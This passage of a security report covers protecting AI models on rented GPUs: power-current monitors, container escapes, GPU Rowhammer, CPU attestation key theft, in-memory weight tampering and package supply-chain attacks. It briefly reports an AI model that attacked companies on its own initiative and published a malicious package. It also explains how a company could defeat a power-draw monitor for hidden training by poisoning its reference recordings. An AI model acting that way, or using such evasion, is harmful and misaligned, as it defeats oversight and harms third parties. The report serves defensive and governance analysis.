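The second approach is to merge many operations into one "fused" kernel and verify that the whole kernel does not leak data. The host then has fewer separate operations to rearrange, but someone still has to verify that fused kernels do not leak data when the host combines them. A company could take this approach without the chip maker's help, but it may be harder to implement, and changing the model might require a new kernel and a new proof.

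Early research suggests that proofs covering several kernels are possible. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove that a pipeline of three kernels produces correct results. The pipeline performs one part of a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its components. The implementation is simple, and the proof does not cover secrecy.

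Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether approved sequences or fused kernels are practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Interpretability may be the hardest case because researchers study a model by reading its intermediate values, which a strict sequence would keep inside the chip.

### Checking a declared workload from the power cable

An outside inspector may only want to know what kind of work a GPU is doing. For example, a company might declare that it uses its GPUs to serve a model, while an international agreement forbids it to train new models. The inspector could ask for the GPU's own activity readings, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that the company's software could invent these readings or replay old ones. They instead used a sensor, owned by the inspector, on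 the GPU's power supply.

In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested whether such a sensor could reveal undeclared work without examples of forbidden work to learn from. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 62 runs, totalling 23.4 hours. The AI runs all used the same small language model (168 million parameters).

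The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during this work and scored how unusual each five-second stretch was. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold for a suspicious score. An alarm started when three of five consecutive, overlapping stretches were suspicious.

Kimpson then disguised training in five ways, for example by alternating it with text generation or running both at once. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

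The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the test gives little evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a busy GPU. The company in this test also did not adapt its disguises to the detector, as a determined company would.

The results depended heavily on the reference recordings:

| Reference recordings | Hidden training | Declared work |
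|---|---|---|
| Model learns all declared work | Detects all 188 episodes | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Model and threshold both use only text generation | Still flags training | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Model learns only text generation, but the threshold also uses idle recordings | Misses all 188 episodes | No alarms |
| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold recordings | Misses the best-disguised run | Fewer stretches flagged than before |

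The second case is a nuisance, but the inspector can see that something is wrong. In the last two, the monitor appears to work but misses hidden training. In the third case, the idle recordings had unusually high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores for training. A company could cause the fourth deliberately by training while the inspector makes the recordings. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 genuine ones was enough to cause this failure.

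The inspector can test the monitor by asking the company to run some training openly. This would reveal the monitor's failure in the third case, where it flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, but not in the fourth, where it caught more than 99% of undisguised training and missed the best-disguised run. Kimpson therefore recommends tests in which the training resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

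An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing also set it off. The method would be much less useful on a GPU rented to the public, where tenants change their programs constantly and nobody declares the work in advance.

### What each check would catch in signed code

Besides leaking weights, as in the earlier example, a validly signed library could try to read another tenant's memory or return wrong results. The methods differ in which of these they would catch:

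| Method | Reading another tenant's memory | Leaking weights | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | Rejects the kernel or requires a runtime check | Misses copies within the application's own memory | Misses them |
| Guardian | Redirects the access to the tenant's own memory | Misses copies within the tenant's own memory | Misses them |
| KernelArmor | Finds out-of-bounds accesses, if it has the source | Misses copies that the stated conditions allow | Finds some that come from overflows or thread conflicts |
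| SentryWard | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Finds them at the matrix sizes it checks |
| Approved sequences or verified fused kernels | Not designed for this | Stop the host from combining operations, but an approved operation can leak unless its verification covers this | Not designed for this |
| Supply current | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Probably misses them |

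The last row is an inference, because Kimpson tested hidden training but not small changes to a kernel. Copying a block of weights takes little time and energy, so it might barely affect the current. If the malicious library was already installed when the inspector made the reference recordings, its behaviour would also count as normal.

Leaks are the hardest of the three to catch, because a multiplication kernel has to read the weights and write a result that depends on them. A memory check cannot distinguish a useful result from a stolen copy if both go where the kernel is allowed to write. Mai and colleagues suggest separating components from different vendors so that each receives only the data it needs. This would help with a library that prepares images, for example, but a multiplication library needs the weights.

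None of these methods analyses the CPU half of the library, which sends the copied weights out. A tenant who cannot inspect that code can still restrict its outgoing connections, as the C8s version of Kubernetes does.

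## Attack experiments against isolation and attestation

Signatures, attestation and code analysis all depend on the underlying machine working as designed. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to escape from containers on GPU hosts, change another tenant's data in GPU memory and extract the keys used to sign attestation reports. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA showed that an attacker who controls part of the machine can alter a model after its files have passed every check.

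Attack experiments show that a protection can fail on the hardware and settings the researchers used, but not how often attackers succeed against real tenants. Providers rarely publish the data needed to estimate that, such as the share of GPU hosts that run outdated software or the number of memory errors on rented cards.

### Container escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the host's GPUs, runs partly with root privileges on the host. Containers on the same machine normally share one operating system kernel, so a flaw in the toolkit can expose every tenant on that machine.

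Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, disclosed such a mistake in July 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to the toolkit's handling of hooks, small programs that run while the host sets up a container. One hook had the host's privileges but accepted settings from the tenant's image, so a hostile image could make the hook run the image's own code. Wiz defined such an image in just three lines. The attacker then controlled the whole host, including any other tenants' containers.

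The attacker needs little more than permission to start a container. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and describes the attack as simple, with no action required from the victim. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8 and GPU Operator version 25.3.1.

The toolkit had a similar flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. ZeroPath describes it as a race condition, in which something could change after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. A hostile image could exploit this gap to reach the host's files. ZeroPath also lists a third flaw, CVE-2025-23359, which involved unsafe file operations. NVIDIA released patches for all three.

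The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation of NVIDIAScape as "none" in an assessment included in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. CISA made the assessment on July 18, 2025, within days of the disclosure, so it is weak evidence about later attacks. The patches protect only the hosts whose owners installed them, and a customer of a managed service usually cannot see which version the host runs.

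### Which admission checks would have stopped a hostile image

The toolkit handles an image only after the image has passed the admission check, so refusing the image would have prevented the attack. The table compares an attacker's own image with a company image that contains the same attack because someone tampered with its base image:

| Admission check | Attacker's own image | Company image with a malicious base |
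|---|---|---|
| Default policy that accepts everything | Starts | Starts |
| Signature policy that each tenant controls | Starts, because the attacker chooses the accepted key | Starts if the company signed it |
| Cluster policy that accepts only the company's signature | Refused | Starts if the company signed it |
| Provenance from an approved build system | Refused | Starts if that system built it |
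| Scan for known flaws in the image's software | Probably starts, because the flawed toolkit is on the host | Probably starts, for the same reason |

The third policy is the one NVIDIA tested with Kyverno. It works well for a company that runs its own cluster, but a public provider cannot adopt it because the provider's business is running other people's images. After Wiz published the flaw, a provider could also have scanned images for the suspicious settings, but few people would have known to look for them before then.

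Separate virtual machines provide protection that does not depend on the signer. NVIDIA describes a design with Kata Containers, software that runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine so that pods do not share the host's kernel. If the toolkit runs inside that virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from the container controls only the virtual machine they were already renting, and would need a second flaw to reach the host.

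### Flipping a bit in a neighbour's model

A tenant can also corrupt a neighbour's data without escaping its own isolated environment. GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can disturb the charge in adjacent rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, for years in ordinary computer memory.

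*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU, using an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. The attacker runs a GPU kernel without special privileges on a card it shares with the victim through time-slicing.

*GPUHammer* reports only eight bit flips across four memory banks, but a single flip was enough to reduce a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can do this much damage because computers store fractions with an exponent, which sets the number's scale. In a common 16-bit format, the exponent takes up five bits. Flipping the highest of these in a weight of 0.01 multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 655. A value that large can dominate the network's later calculations.

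None of the victim's provenance checks would prevent this. The model's signature is valid and its hash matches when the program loads it, but the bit flips later, in memory. The victim could hash the weights again at intervals, but this would reveal the change only after the model had started giving wrong answers. A new GPU attestation report would look normal because it does not measure the weights.

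Knowing who wrote the attacker's kernel does not protect the neighbouring tenant either, because the kernel flips the same bits whoever signed it. If the provider has the attacker's name and a valid signature on the kernel, these could help a later investigation.

Checking the kernel's memory accesses would probably not stop the attack either. A hammering kernel reads only addresses that belong to its own tenant, and the damage to the next row is a physical side effect. Honeycomb's validator could therefore prove that every access is allowed, and Guardian would have no address to redirect. A provider could look for kernels that read the same rows unusually often, but would have to tell them apart from legitimate kernels that also reuse data heavily.

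### Stronger Rowhammer attacks in 2026

NVIDIA responded to the GPUHammer attack in July 2025 by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can detect and repair errors. ECC stopped the attack. AMD's publication *GPUHammer* also recommends ECC for its cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in NVIDIA's A6000.

However, *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that ECC takes up to 10% of a card's speed and 6% of its memory. It also reports that two cloud providers, which it does not name, rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

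The 2026 attacks aim for control of the host as well as damage to a model:

| Attack | Protection it gets past | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | None, as it needs the host's IOMMU to be off | Reads and changes all of the CPU's memory |
| GPUBreach | The IOMMU, but not ECC | Full control of the host |
| GPUThor | ECC | Crashes GPU jobs, silently corrupts data and can lead to full control of the host |

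The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device can reach. It is off in the computer's default settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

These attacks target page tables, the records a GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. After a bit flip in the right entry, one of the attacker's addresses can lead to somebody else's data. Guardian's extra instructions would not prevent this, because the kernel would still use an address inside its own block. The separate address spaces that time-slicing relies on would fail in the same way, even if the driver had no bugs.

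*GPUThor* (2026), from the University of Toronto like GPUHammer, assumes an attacker who can launch ordinary kernels, either beside a victim on a shared card or alone on a rented machine. The memory has a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Earlier attacks diverted it by reading decoy rows about as often as the row next to their target row. GPUThor instead concentrates its reads on that adjacent row.

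According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the GPUThor team hammered four memory banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank. With ECC off, the worst card had 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer.

With so many flips, several sometimes occur in the same small block of memory. The ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three flips can look the same as one, in which case the ECC changes the wrong bit. A day of hammering one bank of an A6000 with ECC on caused one silent corruption of this kind and 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair.

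Each of those 11 errors stopped every kernel on the card until someone reset it. On a shared card, a hostile tenant could therefore interrupt other tenants' work about every two hours. But a provider that monitors its error counters would probably notice a card that needs 11 resets in a day.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained full control of the host on all four cards with ECC on, but The Hacker News reports this only for the A6000.

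The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and AWS, according to CyberInsider. NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, and the team planned to release its code on November 15. The researchers advise providers not to share the affected cards between tenants, to monitor ECC errors and to restrict untrusted GPU programs. Software updates cannot remove the physical weakness from memory chips already in use, but changes to settings or drivers may make it harder to exploit.

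These results all come from cards with GDDR memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory instead, so the flip rates do not apply to them. GPUBreach notes that NVIDIA's security notice covers Hopper and Blackwell GPUs too, and suggests that later research may find attacks on newer chips. Multi-Instance GPU might also help where a chip supports it, because each instance has its own memory controllers, so two tenants' data would probably not be in neighbouring rows.

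### Stealing the key that signs a CPU report

Attestation fails in a more basic way if someone other than the chip can sign the report. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier estimates for comparable equipment were around $170,000.

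These processors encrypt a TEE's memory, but they always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise when a value repeats. The researchers could work out a secret key from the pattern of repeats as the processor calculated with it.

The attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel. With both kinds of access, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). TEE.fail was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Two related attacks on the older DDR4, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

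The keys the team extracted included attestation keys from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a CPU report containing any launch hash they choose. AMD could fix the firmware flaws that previously let researchers forge reports, but a firmware update does not change how existing processors encrypt their memory.

### Why a stolen CPU key also defeats GPU attestation

TEE.fail bypassed the GPU's protection through the CPU, and ran AI workloads with no TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation. It did not extract a key from a GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no memory slot for the attack's device.

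This is because the two reports depend on each other. According to NVIDIA, its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU's TEE. Only the CPU's report covers the software at the other end of the GPU's encrypted connection.

Suppose a company wants to run its private language model on a rented H100, and the provider has a stolen CPU key. The provider starts an ordinary virtual machine that it can read and uses the stolen key to sign a false report identifying the machine as the confidential VM the company expects. The GPU adds a genuine report. Both reports pass verification, so the company sends the key that decrypts its weights.

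The traffic to the GPU is still encrypted, but the provider's own software negotiated the keys, so it can read the weights before they reach the H100. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a job may run for weeks after a single check. Repeating the check would not help while the provider can keep signing false reports.

The timing method SAGE would not be a reliable backup here, because its verifier runs in Intel's SGX, which TEE.fail also affects.

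### "Out of scope" and the customer who distrusts the data centre

AMD does not plan to fix the problem because it considers physical attacks "out of scope" for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential VMs (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). The SL5 draft lists this exclusion among the gaps in current chips.

This position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers. It can also be reasonable for one who trusts the provider as a company but worries about individual employees. Most staff who can log in to a server never enter the building, and locks, cameras and rules against working alone make it harder for the others to install a device unnoticed.

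It is much less convincing for a customer who distrusts the provider itself, or a government that could put pressure on the provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the "platform operator" the physical host, its firmware and the environment that launches confidential VMs, but says the operator must not have the unencrypted weights, the model's keys or the decrypted contents of memory. The operator therefore owns the building, the memory slots and the host's operating system, which is all the access TEE.fail requires.

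A customer could reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors that it knows are in a particular data centre, since each report identifies the processor that signed it. This would block an outsider who extracted a key from a server bought second-hand, but not the data centre's owner. Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

Independent inspections address the weakness more directly. The audits of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, examine how the company sets up its servers. The customer then has to trust the auditor and the provider's physical security, so attestation no longer replaces trust in the data centre.

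Another solution is to design accelerators with physical attackers in the threat model. Graphcore's IPU keeps its working memory on the chip, so an attacker would have no memory module to tap. However, the ITX prototype still exposed its keys on the board.

### Changing a loaded model's answers

On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker can do to a model that is already running. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) presents the demonstration as joint work with NVIDIA.

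The attacker needs control of a component with enough privileges to change the memory of the host or the GPU. Eclypsium lists the operating software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the components that could give an attacker this access. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

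*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two examples that Eclypsium showed on an NVIDIA platform. In one, the team remotely altered a model's weights so that the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and the model's users see no sign of it.

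The attacker changes only the copy in memory, so the files that the tenant checked are still intact. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this, an "integrity gap" between the artifact that the tenant loaded and the state that produces the answers. The model could give altered answers even while its signature, the approved image and the load-time check of the kernels are all valid.

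This kind of change could be harder to notice than the one in GPUHammer. A model whose accuracy falls to 0.1% is obviously broken, but one that gives bad advice only about chest pain might score almost as well as before on a general test. Eclypsium also warns that an attacker could bias a coding model towards insecure code or an unsafe software dependency. If a developer accepted that code, an approved workflow could build and sign it, which would spread the damage beyond the rented machine.

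NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. That fits the design of its confidential mode, but a tenant who rents a GPU without that mode has no such protection from the host. Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to NVIDIA's hardware.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the demonstration. Eclypsium sells products that monitor hardware and firmware, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months earlier. NVIDIA was promoting a new security platform. According to 何, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, so there is little reason to doubt that the attack works. The companies' commercial interest matters more when judging claims about the threat's urgency, because the demonstration started from a privileged position and did not measure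 how often attackers reach one.

### Firmware that outlasts the tenant

An attacker could get that position through firmware that a previous tenant infected. Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that staff use to restart, update and repair the machine remotely. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, warns that these controllers often run outside normal security monitoring and that an intruder in one can be difficult or impossible to detect.

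Eclypsium found in 2019 that an attacker could rent a whole server, put malicious code in its BMC and leave the code there for the next customer. It called this Cloudborne and said the code could survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

In January 2026, a press release carried by SpaceDaily announced two further flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, in BMCs made by Supermicro, a large server manufacturer. The flaws let an attacker install malicious firmware that can remain after the provider prepares the server for a new tenant. Binarly, the company that found them, sells firmware security.

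Renting a whole machine therefore protects a tenant from others who would share it, such as the Rowhammer attacker, but not necessarily from previous tenants. An NVIDIA attestation report would not reveal an infected BMC, because it measures the GPU's firmware. A confidential VM should still keep the BMC from reading the tenant's memory directly. Without one, the tenant depends on the provider to check or replace the BMC's firmware between customers. A signature check on that firmware helps only if the attacker cannot bypass it.

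## Incidents in which trusted suppliers delivered malicious code

Attackers have repeatedly delivered malicious code through suppliers that their victims had good reason to trust. Some stole a supplier's signing certificates or publishing tokens. Others tampered with a build, so the supplier's own release system signed the malware. Build tampering became common in 2026. Most of the cases involve Python or JavaScript packages, which run on the CPU, and none is known to have included a malicious GPU kernel.

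### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

In early 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's internal systems and began publishing stolen files. According to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, the first 20 GB included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign drivers and other programs. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reports that at least two programs NVIDIA had not written soon appeared in VirusTotal, a malware database, with valid-looking NVIDIA signatures.

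Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows could still accept them for drivers. If drivers became invalid when their certificates expired, old hardware would stop working. Windows therefore usually relies on a timestamp to show that the owner signed the driver before the certificate expired. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that this rule applies to certificates issued after July 29, 2015.

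Windows only requires older certificates to lead back to an authority Microsoft supports. NVIDIA's 2011 certificate met that condition, so Windows would load a driver that a thief had signed with it in 2022. Cisco Talos also found attackers using open-source tools to forge the timestamps on driver signatures, which made new signatures look old.

Until Microsoft revoked the stolen Nvidia certificates, companies could block them with a Windows policy, but TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware* reports that this was difficult for ordinary users. Sophos found one of the certificates, by then revoked, on a version of a malicious driver. Sophos points out that revocation happens only after someone notices the malware and tells Microsoft.

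The theft probably put Windows users at much greater risk than cloud tenants, because most GPU servers run Linux, which has its own rules for driver signatures.

### SolarWinds' signed backdoor

The best-known backdoor with a valid signature was in Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In 2020, intruders in SolarWinds' build system replaced a source file with a backdoored version while Orion was compiling, then restored the original. They did not need to steal a signing key, because SolarWinds signed the result itself and distributed it as a normal update for several months. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. Reading the source in SolarWinds' repository would not have revealed the backdoor, because the file there was clean.

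### A stranger's package with PyTorch's name

PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" versions between its stable releases. In December 2022, these depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which contained the Triton compiler. PyTorch hosted the package on its own server but had not registered the name on PyPI, so a stranger was able to upload a different package there under the same name. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI priority and downloaded the stranger's version.

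According to PyTorch, the fake package affected people who installed a nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between December 25 and December 30. The package included a program that collected password files, SSH keys, environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The program ran only if the user's code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch did not report the number of victims. Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

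The attacker did not break into any PyTorch account or steal a key. Pip checked only the package's name, and checking that the package came from PyTorch would have stopped the attack. PyTorch then renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

### Ultralytics: two releases with valid provenance and two without

Ultralytics publishes a widely used library for image-recognition models. On December 4, 2024, a GitHub user proposed two strange-looking changes to its code. According to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*, the proposals exploited a flaw in one of the company's automated workflows. The workflow ran the attacker's commands when it processed the proposals, so nobody at Ultralytics had to accept them.

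The commands planted malicious files in the build cache, which GitHub keeps so that later builds finish faster. Ultralytics' real release workflow then built the cached files into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed within days. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the packages installed a cryptocurrency miner and were available for more than 12 hours.

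The first two malicious versions had valid build provenance because Ultralytics' real workflow had produced them. The attacker uploaded the other two directly, using an old PyPI token that Ultralytics had never revoked, and these had no provenance.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, whose company helped build that system, disagreed. According to the security company Socket, he pointed out that Ultralytics' own workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them correctly.

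The records could not stop the first two releases, but they helped investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations and Sigstore's transparency log showed that these releases came from the workflow, not a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source or enter during the build, and this inference eventually led investigators to the cache. The second pair had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, which pointed to a direct upload.

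An installer could have refused the second pair of releases automatically if it had a record that Ultralytics' releases normally came with provenance. PyPI suggested in 2024 that tools should start doing this. Two years later, PyPI added a security tab and provenance warnings to its website, according to *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (Pogorelec, 2026). These help people who look at the website before installing a package.

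### Stolen tokens at LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, so a LiteLLM server often holds an organisation's access keys for all of them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. The compromised version exposed a PyPI token, which the attacker used to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

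The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimated from LiteLLM's usual download rate that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version automatically. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, people who used its Docker image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

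The attacker had bypassed LiteLLM's official release workflow. A provenance check could have caught this, but LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing, so users had no reason to expect provenance.

The malware stole passwords and keys, which attackers can use to compromise other projects. On April 30, someone who had taken over the publishing account of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, released two malicious versions of it. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that these also stole developers' credentials and published further infected packages. Hugging Face's kernel signatures are meant to stop this kind of account theft, but they would not have helped against the attack described next.

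### TanStack: how malware got valid provenance

TanStack maintains JavaScript libraries for web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. It also reached Mistral's Python package on PyPI (LiteLLM, 2026).

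SLSA (2026), the project that defines the build levels used for NVIDIA's cluster software, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change. One of TanStack's workflows ran the proposed code with the real repository's privileges, before anyone had approved it.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, the planted code searched the build machine's memory for the short-lived token that identified the workflow. It used the token to sign and publish packages directly.

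The malware's provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so even a policy that required all three would have accepted it.

Some reports said the packages had SLSA Level 3 provenance, the level that requires isolated builds. The SLSA project disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. It explains that Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in another's cache and keeps signing secrets out of the build's reach. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument is sound because the attack relied on both cache tampering and access to signing secrets. Level 3 would still not have fixed the careless workflow that first ran the attacker's code.

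Both release runs failed because TanStack's tests detected a problem, but the planted code had already published the packages. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which could have shortened the attack by hours.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the attackers got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

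Similar attacks followed:

- In June, 32 malicious Red Hat packages on npm had valid provenance. According to the software vendor Commit, the attacker used a developer's stolen GitHub credentials to start the normal release process.
- In August, ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).
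- In September, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

Researchers also found a flaw that could have made such attacks much easier. Some packages trusted GitHub repositories whose owners had abandoned the names, and anyone who claimed one of these names could publish to any package that still trusted it (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). GitHub says it has shipped fixes.

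### LiteLLM's own pipeline signs malware

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing and tightened its security. But on October 21, 2026, its release pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The release went to PyPI and LiteLLM's container registries.

Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. PyPI had recommended an approval step in April to make publishing harder for attackers, but this step offers little protection if the attacker can also give the approval.

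*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. It stole cloud credentials and AI access keys, and checked every hour for new code to download and run. If a tenant had installed LiteLLM alongside PyTorch on a rented GPU machine, the malware would have started inside the same process that later loaded the model's weights.

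Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, reports that the release was available for about two hours and that nobody yet knows how many systems installed it. Neely also says that the attacker pointed LiteLLM's pipeline at a lookalike repository. That detail may be inaccurate, because Neely relies on LiteLLM's first incident post, parts of which LiteLLM later found to be wrong.

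Singh compared the source files in the PyPI release with LiteLLM's public repository. The release did not match the commit its version tag pointed to. It was closest to a later commit, with edits to five files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth added one line, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool include a folder of malicious files. No public commit contained that line or the folder.

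This kind of comparison is much easier than making a build fully reproducible, but someone has to separate the suspicious edits from the routine ones.

Two days after the October attack, LiteLLM replaced the key it used to sign container images. In November, it switched to short-lived Sigstore keys, which would not have stopped the attack if the compromised pipeline could still request signatures.

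In November, attackers also hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). They published two malicious versions within 33 minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* found that these, too, ran whenever Python started, and that they searched for credentials to Microsoft's cloud.

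### When the supplier is the attacker

In all these cases, an outsider abused a supplier's name, keys or systems. A supplier can also choose to publish malicious code. In November 2024, PyPI investigated `aiocpa`, a package for a cryptocurrency payment service, and found that the package's own maintainer was adding hidden code that stole users' credentials.

Replacing keys or cleaning up the build system does not help when the attacker is the supplier itself, because the supplier legitimately owns both. Users have to detect the malicious behaviour or stop using the supplier.

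There seems to be no public case of a vendor deliberately shipping malicious GPU kernels, accelerator drivers or firmware. Such a case could be hard to recognise, because a dishonest vendor could claim that someone had stolen its credentials.

G DATA (2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic AI model attacked companies on its own initiative and put a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for less than an hour but infected 15 systems.

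### Which countermeasures would have worked

The table compares seven countermeasures, on these assumptions:

- **Signature:** users accept only files with the supplier's valid signature.
- **Allow-list:** users accept only listed hashes, and add a new release after it has been public for three days.
- **Provenance:** users require build provenance that names the supplier's usual repository and workflow.
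- **Rebuild:** someone with access to the source can reproduce the release exactly and compare the results.
- **Source review:** an outsider reads the code in the supplier's repository.
- **Log:** the supplier watches a public log of everything released under its identity.
- **Revocation:** the supplier cancels a stolen key or token after discovering the attack.

"Prevents" means that users would have refused the file, and "exposes" means that someone could have noticed the problem, possibly after users had installed the file.

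| Case | Signature | Allow-list | Provenance | Rebuild | Source review | Log | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA certificates | Misses | Prevents | Prevents | Not applicable | Not applicable | Exposes | Limits harm |
| SolarWinds | Misses | Misses | Misses | Exposes | Misses | Misses | Limits harm |
| torchtriton | Prevents | Limits harm | Prevents | Exposes | Misses | Misses | No stolen key |
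| Ultralytics, first two versions | Misses | Prevents | Misses | Exposes | Misses | Misses | Limits harm |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Exposes | Misses | Exposes | Limits harm |
| LiteLLM, March | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Exposes | Misses | Exposes | Limits harm |
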